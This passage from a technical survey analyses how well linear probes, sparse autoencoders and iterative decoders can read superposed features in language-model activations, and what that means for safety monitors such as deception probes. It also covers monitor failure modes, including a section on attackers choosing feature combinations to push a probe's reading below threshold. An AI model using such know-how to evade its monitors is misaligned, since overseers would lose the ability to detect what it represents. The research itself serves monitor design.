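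Take ε = ½. In each row of the response matrix, the k largest responses to other features can add up to at most ½ in size, or some combination would break the guarantee. If m is greater than k², the squares in the row are largest in total when every response is 1/(2k), which makes them add up to about m/(4k²). After rescaling each row to put a 1 on the diagonal, the squares of all the entries in the matrix add up to at most about m(1 + m/(4k²)). But a matrix of rank d whose diagonal adds up to m must have squares that add up to at least m²/d, whether or not it is symmetric. So the width must be at least about

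m/(1 + m/(4k²))

For a million features and a width of 4,096, this rules out any k above 32. The mutually unbiased axes are therefore the best possible arrangement under this standard, and no other choice of probes can extend the guarantee.

The same calculation shows how many features lose their guarantee at higher loads, because it applies to any subset of features whose probes all meet the standard. When the subset has fewer than k² members, the squares in a row add up to at most about ¼, so the subset can have at most about 1.25d members. At k = 100, only about 5,100 of the million features can have probes that work for every combination. A monitor's target could be among them, since a layer could give an important feature a dimension almost to itself, but the theory doesn't show which features a trained model would favour in this way.

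### The figures of 920 and 20,000 dimensions

According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovering a million concepts with 100 active takes only about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear decoder, but about 20,000 with a linear one. By these estimates, a typical width of 4,096 is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

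The figures come from putting m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 into the two formulas:

- k ln(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 = 921
- (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 = 20,000

Both formulas describe growth up to an unknown constant, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues in effect set both constants to 1. Using base 2 for the logarithms changes the nonlinear figure to 1,329 but leaves the linear one unchanged because its two logarithms change by the same factor. The nonlinear formula also gives a sufficient width, while the linear one gives a necessary width.

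A more serious problem with the linear figure is that Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only when ε is greater than k^(3/2)√5/√m, which is 2.2 for these values. A probe that always reads zero is never wrong by more than 1, so a guarantee that allows an error of 2.2 is worthless. The proof fails at the step that requires an interfering pair in every group of r features. Here r is about 2,494, and a layer of width 4,096 could give each of 2,494 features its own dimension, so a group needn't contain any interference. For ε = ½ and k = 100, the condition requires more than 20 million features. With a million features and the same ε, it holds only up to k = 36.

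The version for features that are 0 or 1 doesn't support the figure either. Its only stated condition is that k is less than √m, but its proof uses Alon's theorem in a way that requires m to exceed k²(4k + 1), which is about 4 million.

A width of 4,096 is still far too small for this guarantee, as the illustration claims. The explicit calculation above gives a minimum of about 38,000 dimensions for ε = ½, nearly twice the published figure. Even if the permitted error rises almost to 1, the minimum is above 9,000. Mutually unbiased axes in 65,536 dimensions have overlaps of at most 1/256, which is enough for 128 active features. The width needed for 100 active features is therefore between about 38,000 and 65,536.

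A probe can work on most inputs with 100 active features at smaller widths than these, because the combinations it fails on are those in which nearly all the features push its reading in the same direction.

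## Reading typical combinations

Such one-sided combinations are rare. Suppose that 100 features are active, that the feature a probe is meant to detect is absent, and that each active feature shifts the probe's reading by 1/64, up or down with equal chance. If all 100 shifted it up, the reading would be 1.56, about three times the threshold of one half. The reading crosses the threshold only if at least 67 features shift it up. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300, the same as the chance of getting at least 67 heads in 100 coin tosses.

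### Why interference grows as √(k/d)

In a real layer the shifts also differ in size, but they cancel in much the same way if the feature directions are random:

1. Choose the axes so that the probe's direction is the first axis. Another feature's overlap with the probe is then the first coordinate of that feature's direction.
2. Every direction has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. In a random direction no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the overlap has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d.
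3. If k features are active with a value of 1 and their directions are independent, their variances add up to k/d. The standard deviation of the interference is the square root of this, √(k/d).

The worst-case bound, k times the largest overlap, doubles when k doubles. Typical interference rises only by a factor of 1.4, and doubling the width cancels that rise. To keep the error rate fixed, the width therefore has to grow only in proportion to k, not almost as fast as k² as the worst-case bound would require.

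Weak features also matter less than in the worst case. A feature with value z adds z²/d to the variance, so a hundred features at a tenth of full strength add as much variance as one at full strength, whereas the worst-case bound counts them as ten.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, computed the average squared error of linear readings for random directions in 32 to 128 dimensions, with eight features per dimension and 1 to 128 features active. The error was within 3% of k/d in all 24 settings. They also prove that when the active set is random and each probe reads its own feature at full value, no arrangement of the directions can bring the squared interference, averaged over all features, much below k/d. In the running example, a careful arrangement raises the worst-case guarantee from 4 active features to 32, but it can't lower this average.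 It can only reduce interference for some features by increasing it for others.

### One probe or a million

The sum of many small independent shifts is close to normally distributed, so the normal distribution gives the error rates for the running example. At k = 100 the standard deviation is 10/64, or 0.156, so the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | False positive rate of one probe | False positives in a scan of all features | Present features missed in a scan |
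|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.0003% | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.07% | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 1.2% | 11,800 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 0.313 | 5.5% | 54,800 | 22 |

Monitoring one concept and decoding everything have different limits because a full scan tests a million features, and each test can be wrong. At k = 100, a probe for one concept gives a false positive on 0.07% of the activation vectors that lack it. A full scan of a single vector finds nearly all of the 100 features present but also lists about 690 that are absent, so about seven in eight of the listed features are wrong.

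For a scan to have less than a 1% chance of any false positive, each feature's false positive rate must be below 1 in 100 million. That requires a threshold of 5.6 standard deviations, which limits k to about 32. A single probe with a 1% false positive rate needs a threshold of only 2.3 standard deviations, so k can reach about 190. The scan's limit falls slowly as features are added to the layer, but the single probe's limit doesn't change.

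A low false positive rate can still be too high if the concept is rare. With 100 of a million features active, the average feature is present in 1 activation vector out of 10,000, while its probe fires falsely in about 7 out of 10,000. Most of that probe's alarms are therefore false, as are most of the features flagged in the scan.

Raising the scan's threshold to 0.7 reduces the expected number of false positives at k = 100 from 690 to about 4, but the scan then misses about 3 of the 100 present features. Borobia and colleagues also found that higher thresholds helped in simulations with 65,536 random directions in 256 dimensions. With a threshold of 0.4, they reliably recovered the exact active set (in at least 95% of trials) only when a single feature was active. With 0.5 they could do so for up to two active features, and with 0.6 for up to four. However, real features vary in strength,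 and a higher threshold misses more of the weak ones.

Where a probe reads in the model can affect which kind of error grows as more features become active. Many language models normalise each activation vector, rescaling it to a fixed length, before using it. As Vompa points out, this changes the signal and the interference by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether some threshold could separate them. But it does affect how well a fixed threshold works. The sum of k nearly orthogonal directions has a length of about √k, so after rescaling, the average reading for a present feature shrinks as 1/√k while the spread of the interference stays the same. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at half the average reading for 25 active features. At 100 active features, the average reading has fallen to that threshold, so the probe misses about half of the cases it should catch, while its false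 positive rate doesn't rise.

### A bound for random directions

The normal distribution is only an approximation. Vompa proves a bound that holds at every width:

1. Let U be the overlap of two random directions. For any number λ, the average of e^(λU) is at most e^(λ²/(2d)).
2. The overlaps of k active features with a probe are independent, so the same average for their sum is at most e^(kλ²/(2d)).
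3. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity is rarely many times larger than its average. Choosing the best λ gives a chance of at most 2e^(−dt²/(2k)) that the interference exceeds t in size.
4. Adding up this chance over all m features gives the chance that any of them fails.

Requiring the total to be at most δ leads to the condition

d ≥ 2k/((1 − α)²ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

Here ε is the permitted error in a reading and α is the share of it set aside for noise that doesn't come from other features. In the running example, with ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and no noise, the right-hand side is about 153 times k, the number of active features, so a width of 4,096 is enough for 26 active features. Setting aside a fifth of the permitted error for noise lowers that number to 17. For 100 active features without noise, the condition requires about 15,300 dimensions, compared with at least 38,000 for the worst-case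 guarantee. A single probe doesn't need the fourth step, and without that step the same bound allows up to 96 active features at a width of 4,096.

Vompa splits the chance of failure into two parts. An inactive feature receives interference from all k active features, which can cause a false positive, while an active feature receives it from only the other k − 1, which can cause a false negative. For one probe, the two rates are almost equal. But a scan covers m − k inactive features and only k active ones, so nearly all the errors are false positives, as the last two columns of the table show.

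Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features, 64 to 512 dimensions and nine values of ε. In settings where decoding usually succeeded, the observed failure rate was close to an estimate based on the normal distribution. This was true whether the entries of the direction vectors were random signs or came from a normal or a Laplace distribution. The comparison includes only settings with at least 100 failures, so it doesn't test failure rates below 0.25%. All the directions were synthetic, and Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

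### When the directions are fixed

Vompa's theorem applies to a fixed active set and random directions, whereas a trained layer has fixed directions and varying inputs. Borobia and colleagues warn of this difference when discussing a similar theorem of their own. A result for fixed directions needs extra conditions, which a trained layer may or may not satisfy.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove such a result for the toy models' decoder, as well as worst-case limits. In the random version, each feature is active independently with the same probability. If the directions are spread evenly through the space and the largest overlap is well below 1/log m, the decoder can handle up to order d/log m active features and, with high probability, identify exactly which ones are active.

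For equiangular tight frames, the worst-case limit on active features is about √d/2 when there are many more features than dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the model with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where any two directions have an overlap of size 1/7. Their formula guarantees recovery only up to three active features here, but they show a combination of six that the decoder reads correctly.

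At practical widths, the constants can make the random theorem weaker than the worst-case guarantee. With a 1% chance of failure, the random theorem covers about 16 active features on the mutually unbiased axes of the running example, while the worst-case guarantee covers 32. It covers none for random directions, because their largest overlap, about 0.116, is too big. The random theorem eventually covers more as the width grows, because d/log m grows faster than √d. At a width of 16,384, Vompa's condition would cover 107 active features, while the worst-case limit would be 64. At a width of 4,096, the main benefit of typical combinations is therefore for single probes, which can tolerate an occasional error.

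### Concepts that occur together

Concepts don't occur independently in real text. A passage about a bank transfer is likely to mention accounts, amounts and dates, and if the directions for these concepts are also related, their contributions to the interference don't cancel as independent ones would. Shi and colleagues explain that the average error of a linear readout depends on both how features vary together and how their directions overlap.

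Suppose the 100 active features come in ten groups of ten, with an overlap of one third between any two features in the same group. The sum of the ten directions in a group then has a squared length of 10 + 90/3 = 40, compared with 10 if they were perpendicular. This quadruples the variance of the interference on an unrelated probe, so the standard deviation doubles from 0.156 to 0.313. The false positive rate rises from 0.07% to 5.5%, the same as if 400 independent features were active.

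The effect is stronger when the active features are related to the probe's target. If two of the 100 each have an overlap of 0.2 with the probe, they raise the average reading of an absent feature to 0.4. Ordinary interference from the other 98 then pushes the reading over the threshold about 26% of the time. A deception monitor might have this problem with a novel about a fraudster. Training the probe on harmless examples of this kind would reduce the overlap, but developers would have to anticipate them.

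If a probe's overlaps average 0.005 instead of zero, 100 active features raise its reading by 0.5 on average, even though 0.005 is less than a third of the overlaps' typical size. This part of the interference grows in proportion to k, not √k. The bias in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorem subtracts it, but the correct bias depends on how many features are usually active, so a bias fitted to ordinary text would be too small for text that activates more features. If the overlaps come from a single component that many features share, a probe orthogonal to that component can avoid the problem.

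Correlation can also make features easier to read. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly separate dimensions. When one of these words was the only input, the network reconstructed it with an R² near zero. In real passages, where related words were present, R² was above 0.5. The network reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than alone in 81% of the passages containing it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

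In unusual combinations, this help can cause false positives, as in the December payroll file, but unusual combinations can also cause false negatives. If reading a feature depends on the features that usually appear with it, it may be unreadable without them. A monitor could therefore miss a familiar concept in an unfamiliar setting, even if few features are active.

Frequency also affects how the networks store a word. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. If language models behave similarly, linear probes would work best on common concepts, but safety monitors often look for rare ones.

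### Combinations that an attacker chooses

The typical-case results do not protect a monitor against someone who chooses which features are active. With random directions, the eight worst features for a probe can shift its reading by about 0.56, enough to lower the reading of a present feature from 1 to 0.44, just below the threshold. Interference this large rarely occurs by chance, even with 100 active features.

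Finding the eight features is difficult without access to the model's activations or repeated feedback from the monitor. The attacker must also write text that activates them at the same position as the target, without activating many others that push the reading back up. But such an attack involves few features, so it doesn't need a long or visibly crowded input.

### How trained dictionaries differ from random ones

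Borobia and colleagues compared 40 released sets of trained directions with random sets of the same shape. The trained sets were 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from the feed-forward layers of a small language model. Their widths ranged from 576 to 4,096, and they had 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension. For each set, trained or random, they calculated the lowest average squared interference that any linear probes could achieve, as a multiple of the theoretical minimum. The random sets scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 trained sets scored worse, between 1.006 and 1.202.

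This difference is small on average. Even at the highest score, from a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of interference is only about 10% higher. In the running example, that would raise a single probe's false positive rate at k = 100 from 0.07% to 0.18%. If active features were chosen at random, the √(k/d) law would give a good estimate of interference for the average feature in these dictionaries.

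Individual features can receive much more interference than the average feature. Borobia and colleagues attribute the whole excess to uneven leverage. A feature's leverage is close to 1 if it shares almost none of its dimension with other features, and low if a combination of other features can easily reproduce its direction. The leverages always add up to d, so higher leverage for one feature means lower leverage for others. A feature with half the average leverage receives about twice as much squared interference as one with average leverage, even with the best linear probe. At k = 100 in the running example, its false positive rate would be about 1.2%. The standard deviation of leverage was between 9% and 47% of the mean in the trained sets, but at most 2% in the random ones.

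The unevenness seems to come from what the language model has learned. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on ten layers of the small language model SmolLM2-135M, then trained SAEs in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs from the random copy scored between 1.004 and 1.007, close to the score for random directions, and lower than the SAEs from the trained model at every layer. The researchers know of no other such pair of SAE sets, so the result rests on one model.

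A score near the minimum doesn't prove that features are readable. Borobia and colleagues give the example of several identical copies of one set of perpendicular axes. This arrangement has the lowest possible average squared interference, but every feature has a twin with the same direction, so no decoder can tell the two apart. A probe for one would fire whenever the other was active. If each feature is rarely active, this hardly affects the probe's average error, but the probe would fail constantly in a document where the twin concept is often active.

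The trained sets also reach their worst-case limits with fewer active features. Using leverage alone, Borobia and colleagues show that each of the 40 sets has at least one feature that no linear probe can read correctly for every combination up to a certain size. That size is between 13 and 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than the same calculation gives for random directions. They stress that this worst-case result doesn't measure how often monitors fail in practice. The scores also describe the SAE's directions, which only estimate the model's own features and may include some that never become active on real data.

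Training can produce far worse arrangements in small networks. Borobia and colleagues trained networks of up to 400 neurons to apply a ReLU to each input separately, with two or four times as many inputs as neurons. When the training loss was the usual squared error, the networks with twice as many inputs as neurons had an average squared interference 19 to 32 times the minimum. In each of those networks, no linear probe could read the worst-placed feature reliably once two features could be active. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, this average was within 0.1% of the minimum. With that loss and 200 neurons, linear probes could read every feature in any combination of up to eight, compared with six for random directions.

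## Recovering features with nonlinear methods and sparse autoencoders

Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear decoder can search all the features together for the smallest set whose scaled directions add up to the activation vector. If it finds the right set, interference disappears, because each part of the vector is assigned to the feature that produced it. The theory behind such decoders is compressed sensing, which recovers a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a short list of measurements.

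### Why a width of order k log(m/k) is enough

Checking every possible set of active features is infeasible with a million features. Compressed sensing instead considers all the lists of feature values that reproduce the activation vector and chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which computers can find efficiently. Garg and colleagues restate the classical theorem that, at a width of order k log(m/k), some choice of feature directions lets this method recover the exact values for every input with up to k active features. With a nonlinear decoder, then, even a worst-case guarantee needs a width that grows only roughly in proportion to k.

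The reasoning has three steps:

1. Two lists with up to k active features each differ in at most 2k places. If both produced the same activation vector, their difference would produce zero. Recovery therefore requires that no combination of up to 2k directions cancels out.
2. With noise, combinations that nearly cancel are also a problem. The restricted isometry property excludes them. It requires that, for every list with at most 2k nonzero values, the squared length of the resulting activation vector is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of the list. If δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the smallest-sum method also tolerates noise.
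3. For random directions, the chance that a given list breaks this rule shrinks exponentially as the width grows. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose 2k features from m is of order k log(m/k), so a width of that order is enough to make a failure unlikely for all the choices together.

For two directions, δ is the size of their overlap. For larger sets, it also limits how far many small overlaps can add up. The five evenly spaced directions in a plane lack this property. The directions of two features on either side of a third add up to 0.62 times the third one's direction, so the sparsest explanation of the resulting vector is the third feature alone, even though it is inactive.

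### Removing interference step by step

Suppose the directions for French and cooking are perpendicular, and each has an overlap of 0.4 with the direction for law. In a text where French is active at 1, cooking at 0.6 and law at 0, the linear readings are 1 for French, 0.6 for cooking and 0.64 for law. Law is absent but has a higher reading than cooking, so no single threshold can separate the present features from the absent one.

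Iterative hard thresholding solves this by repeating two steps. It keeps only the largest estimates, here two, and sets the rest to zero. It then computes the activation vector those estimates would produce, subtracts it from the actual one, reads the remainder and adds the new readings to the estimates.

| Stage | French | Cooking | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the activation vector | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
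| Keep the two largest | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Add the readings of the remainder | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Keep the two largest | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Add the readings of the remainder | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Keep the two largest | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first choice, French and law, is wrong, but the correction lowers both and raises cooking because French and law at those strengths would produce higher readings for both than the vector gives. Specially fitted probes could also separate these three features, but such probes can't exist for every feature in a layer with far more features than dimensions.

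A related method, ISTA, doesn't need to know how many features are active. In each round it moves every estimate a small amount towards zero and sets to zero any that would cross it. FISTA is a faster version that typically takes 100 to 300 rounds for each activation vector.

### A sudden failure

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested FISTA on synthetic data with 50 to 200 features, 3 to 10 of them active, and gave it the true feature directions. Recovery jumped from poor to nearly perfect once the width passed about 2k ln(m/k), and the jump was sharper with more features. The factor of 2 doubles the earlier estimate of 920 dimensions for 100 active features to about 1,840, still well below 4,096.

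If the same formula holds at the scale of the running example, FISTA could recover up to about 246 active features, while linear probes can guarantee only 32. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the jump was measured on randomly drawn inputs, not on every possible combination.

As more features become active, a linear probe gets worse gradually, but this kind of decoder works almost perfectly up to a point and then fails abruptly. Beyond that point, some wrong list of features usually reproduces the activation vector with a smaller sum than the true list, so the decoder returns the wrong list. The mistake can't be detected from the reconstruction error, because the wrong list fits the vector as well as the true one would.

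### Why a standard sparse autoencoder does not do this

An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, which compressed sensing also needs, but the SAE's encoder applies only one linear map and a threshold, with no rounds of correction. In the French and cooking example, an encoder that used the feature directions and kept the two largest readings would stop at the second row and output French and law.

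*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference. Training produces one fast calculation that approximates the result of a slow search but can miss a better sparse solution. The benefit is speed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and refits their values after each choice. For an ordinary SAE, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster.

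### The fixed budget

Many SAEs use a rule called TopK, which, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, keeps a fixed number of latents (the SAE's learned features) for every input. If an SAE keeps 32 latents, each standing for one feature, and 100 features are active, it can represent at most 32% of them, no matter how wide the layer is or how accurate the dictionary is. TopK drops the latents with the lowest activations, so a weak sign of deception would be among the first things lost when many features are active. A linear probe on the same activation vector does not have this limit.

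Training might reduce the loss by giving a common combination of features its own latent, but this wouldn't help with the unusual combinations in agent transcripts. The budget also causes errors on simple inputs. If only five features are active, latents that interference has raised above zero can fill up to 27 remaining places. The number of active latents is therefore nearly useless as a measure of how many features a text activates.

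SAEs that use a plain ReLU don't fix the number of active latents, so more latents can activate when an input contains more concepts. But only each latent's learned threshold limits interference, so the extra latents may be false positives.

### Testing new combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied what happens when features from a decoder's training data appear in new combinations. Their smallest example has three features in a plane, like French, cooking and law in the triangle, but the arrow for French is twice as long. The task is to determine whether French is above one half. The training texts contain either French with cooking or cooking with law, and the test texts contain French with law.

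A linear classifier can be perfect in training if its weights are perpendicular to the cooking direction, but law lowers its score. On the test texts, it detects French only when French's value is greater than one half plus half of law's value. If all values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses half of the cases it should catch but produces no false positives. A nonlinear decoder can avoid these misses because, when at most two features are active, each pair produces vectors in its own third of the plane.

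The larger experiments used random directions and up to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active. The target feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. The researchers compared a linear probe and several kinds of SAE with two versions of FISTA, one using the true directions (the oracle) and one learning its own dictionary. They measured accuracy by training the same kind of simple classifier on each method's output.

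When given the true directions, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size, so the activation vectors still contained the information. With up to 500 features, FISTA using a learned dictionary scored 92% and the linear probe scored 83%. With more features, the learned dictionary got worse, and FISTA using it scored lower than the probe. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over using the activation vectors directly.

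The researchers also varied how many of the 1,000 features were active, increasing the width with that number so that recovery remained possible in theory. They scored each method by how well its best single output distinguished cases where the target was above one half from those where it was not. As more features became active, the linear probe's AUROC on new combinations fell from 0.97 to 0.88. The scores for SAEs and for FISTA with a learned dictionary fell towards 0.5, which is chance, while the oracle's stayed near 1. This is direct evidence that SAEs can fail as more features become active, though only on synthetic data.

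### Wrong dictionaries

An SAE could fail because its encoder picks the wrong directions from a good dictionary, or because the dictionary itself is wrong. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They measured recovery by the correlation between recovered and true feature values, where 1 is perfect. For most SAEs the replacement made little difference. Scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when FISTA learned its own dictionary successfully.

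With 5,000 features, the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents when 10 features were present, and fewer than 1% of those latents were correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% were correct.

The exception was TopK with 100 features. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with that dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. The SAE's own encoder was much less accurate, as only about half of the latents it activated were correct. Although dictionaries were the main problem overall, the encoder limits accuracy when the dictionary is good.

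A more powerful encoder can still fail on combinations of features that were absent from training. In the three-feature example, the researchers added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder. The SAE then reconstructed the training combinations almost perfectly, but it encoded every example of the new combination as one of the training combinations.

The results at large sizes may exaggerate the problem for real SAEs. Those experiments used 5,000 training examples. With 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared in only about ten examples, whereas developers train SAEs on far more data. But a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the SAEs' low scores. With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised the score of FISTA with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. The TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with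 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

### Results on language models

Nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how useful each method's output was for classifying text. They used eight tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review or a person's profession from a biography.

| Mean accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
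|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Classifier on SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Classifier on FISTA with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. This shows that iterative decoding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but its advantage over the linear probe was less than 0.2 percentage points on both models. The tests didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, so they don't show whether FISTA would do better on unusual text. The researchers know of no public natural-language benchmark that holds out such combinations.

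### Adding correction rounds to the encoder

Vompa built IHT-SAE, an SAE whose encoder refines the output of a TopK encoder by iterative hard thresholding. In each round, the encoder compares the part of the activation not yet reconstructed with the SAE's dictionary, uses the result to adjust all the feature estimates by a learned step size, and keeps only the largest, up to a fixed number. In synthetic tests with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, these rounds recovered active features beyond the limits of a linear readout.

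Vompa then trained SAEs with a budget of 32 on CLIP, a model that links images and text, and on the language model Qwen3-4B. The comparison included matching pursuit, which repeatedly takes the feature with the highest reading and subtracts its contribution. In the table, added loss is how much worse the model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

| Encoder | CLIP: R² of reconstruction | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
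|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, eight rounds cut the added loss by more than half. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds made almost no difference and further rounds made the result worse, while matching pursuit more than halved the added loss. Vompa attributes this to the language model having a few extremely strong features. Matching pursuit removes these first, so they no longer distort the readings of weaker ones.

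Matching pursuit never revises an earlier choice. If two active features overlap, the first estimate absorbs part of the second feature's contribution, and the error remains. Both methods also limit the number of active latents, so with a limit of 32, neither can identify 100 active features. The Qwen3-4B test used simple children's stories and measured reconstruction, so it doesn't show how either encoder would handle dense text.

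### Whether a model can use features that a linear probe cannot read

If iterative decoding can recover features that linear probes miss, a language model might do something similar internally. A monitor could then miss a concept that affects the model's behaviour. Vompa points to a proof that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can perform iterative decoding across their layers. The proof shows that a model could use features this way, but Vompa describes the connection to how language models actually work as speculative.

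In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a network with overlapping features can detect every pair of features that are active together. Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, rather than to a single pair, and the neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To check a particular pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. Other active features also trigger some of these neurons, but they change the average only slightly if few features are active.

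Small errors would grow if they passed through many such layers, so the design includes layers that remove them:

1. Each feature has its own random set of neurons, with a random sign for each.
2. The layer reads all the features linearly, with some interference, and writes each reading to that feature's neurons.
3. Because the signs are random, the errors arriving at a neuron mostly cancel. If the total is below one third, the neuron's value is still close to the correct whole number.
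4. An activation function built from ReLUs rounds the value to that number, which removes the error completely.

With such layers, a deep network of width d can carry out computations on about d^1.5 features at a time, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a similar method. Their network estimates all the features from the compressed vector, computes with them and compresses the result again, and thresholds then set the remaining small errors to zero. It never has to hold the full list of features, because each expansion and the compression after it combine into a single d × d matrix. This design handles nearly d² features, and Adler and Shavit prove that no design can do much better:

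1. Consider the task of rearranging m features into a given order. There are m! possible orders, and a network needs different weights for each, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is of order m log m.
2. A layer with d neurons has d² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the layer holds of order d² bits.
3. So d² must be at least of order m log m, and the layer can compute at most of order d²/log d features.

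The limit applies to any architecture, even one that gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half. It does not apply to storing features without computing with them. For a width of 4,096, d²/log₂ d is about 1.4 million. This is only a rough guide because the constant is unknown, but it suggests that the million features in the running example are close to the most a layer could compute with.

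In both designs, every layer begins with a linear reading that is accurate enough for thresholds to remove its errors. A linear probe could therefore read the same features, so these designs don't support the worry that some features are hidden from linear probes. Hänni and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a probe can detect a combination of features the model never uses. They prove that even a layer with random weights makes pairs of features linearly readable.

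The guarantees also hold only when few features are active. The proof for the rounding layer requires the number of active features to stay below about the cube root of the width (16 for a width of 4,096), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's construction becomes wider by a factor of v2ᵛ for v active features, so going from 2 to 10 makes it 1,280 times wider. They don't prove that this growth is unavoidable. When more features are active than a rounding layer can handle, a large enough error makes a neuron round to the wrong number, and later layers use that number as if it were correct. In a very dense context, interference could therefore cause errors in the model's own computation as well as in the monitor's readings.

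Evidence that trained models work this way is limited. Both theories, like the running example, use features that are either on or off. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the usual way. This technique routes the inputs of each computation to a shared set of neurons. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, as weak evidence of error correction, because slightly changing an activation vector barely affected the output. If language models correct errors between layers, a probe just after a correction would receive less interference than one just before it.

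## How many features are active at one token

The limits on k apply to each activation vector separately, and a transcript of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 vectors in every layer. The relevant count is therefore the number of features active at a late token, which depends on how much of the earlier text the model carries into each new position. This count is not enough for a monitor that averages the vectors of many tokens before reading them, because the average mixes features from all of those tokens.

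### How a transformer uses earlier text

In each layer, an attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from every position so far. It then adds information from the best-matching positions to the current vector. The earlier vectors stay available, so the model can retrieve a fact from where it first appeared instead of carrying it through every position. If the third line of a transcript contains an account number, the tokens on line 300 don't need to carry it unless the model uses it there.

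Predicting the next token often requires information from only a few distant tokens. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), a model could predict the last token of a 128-token passage nearly as well using a few distant tokens as using all of them. But those passages were far shorter than agent transcripts, and a vector may hold more information than the next prediction requires.

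### Why the count might still grow

Some features describe the context as a whole, such as its topic, language or current task, and may stay active for many tokens. Even so, the number of features active at once can level off as the text gets longer. If two features become active at each token and each lasts 25 tokens on average, about 50 are active at once, whether the text has 500 tokens or 50,000. The number keeps rising only if features become active faster than they fade, for example if a model kept features for every instruction, file name and error message active until the end of a task.

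The number of active features could also be high at particular positions. A model might store a summary of a sentence at its full stop, and an agent's choice of next action at a given token may depend on many earlier facts.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how long features last. In ordinary SAEs, they found that after a latent activated, later activation vectors stayed unusually well aligned with its direction. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. They then built an SAE in which each latent has a state that carries over from token to token:

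new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × new activation

The value of λ is learned separately for each latent. An activation's effect halves every token when λ = 0.5 and every 69 tokens when λ = 0.99. In the small models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most latents ended up with short timescales and a few with long ones. The slower latents activated disproportionately often at punctuation and conjunctions, and the faster ones at nouns, which fits the idea of summary positions.

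About 22 of the SAE's latents activated per token, but 400 to 500 had a state above zero. That larger number levelled off during training, though this doesn't show how it changes with position in a text. The number also includes faint remains of earlier activations, which add little to typical interference. The SAE reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs even when it used only 20 entries of the state per token.

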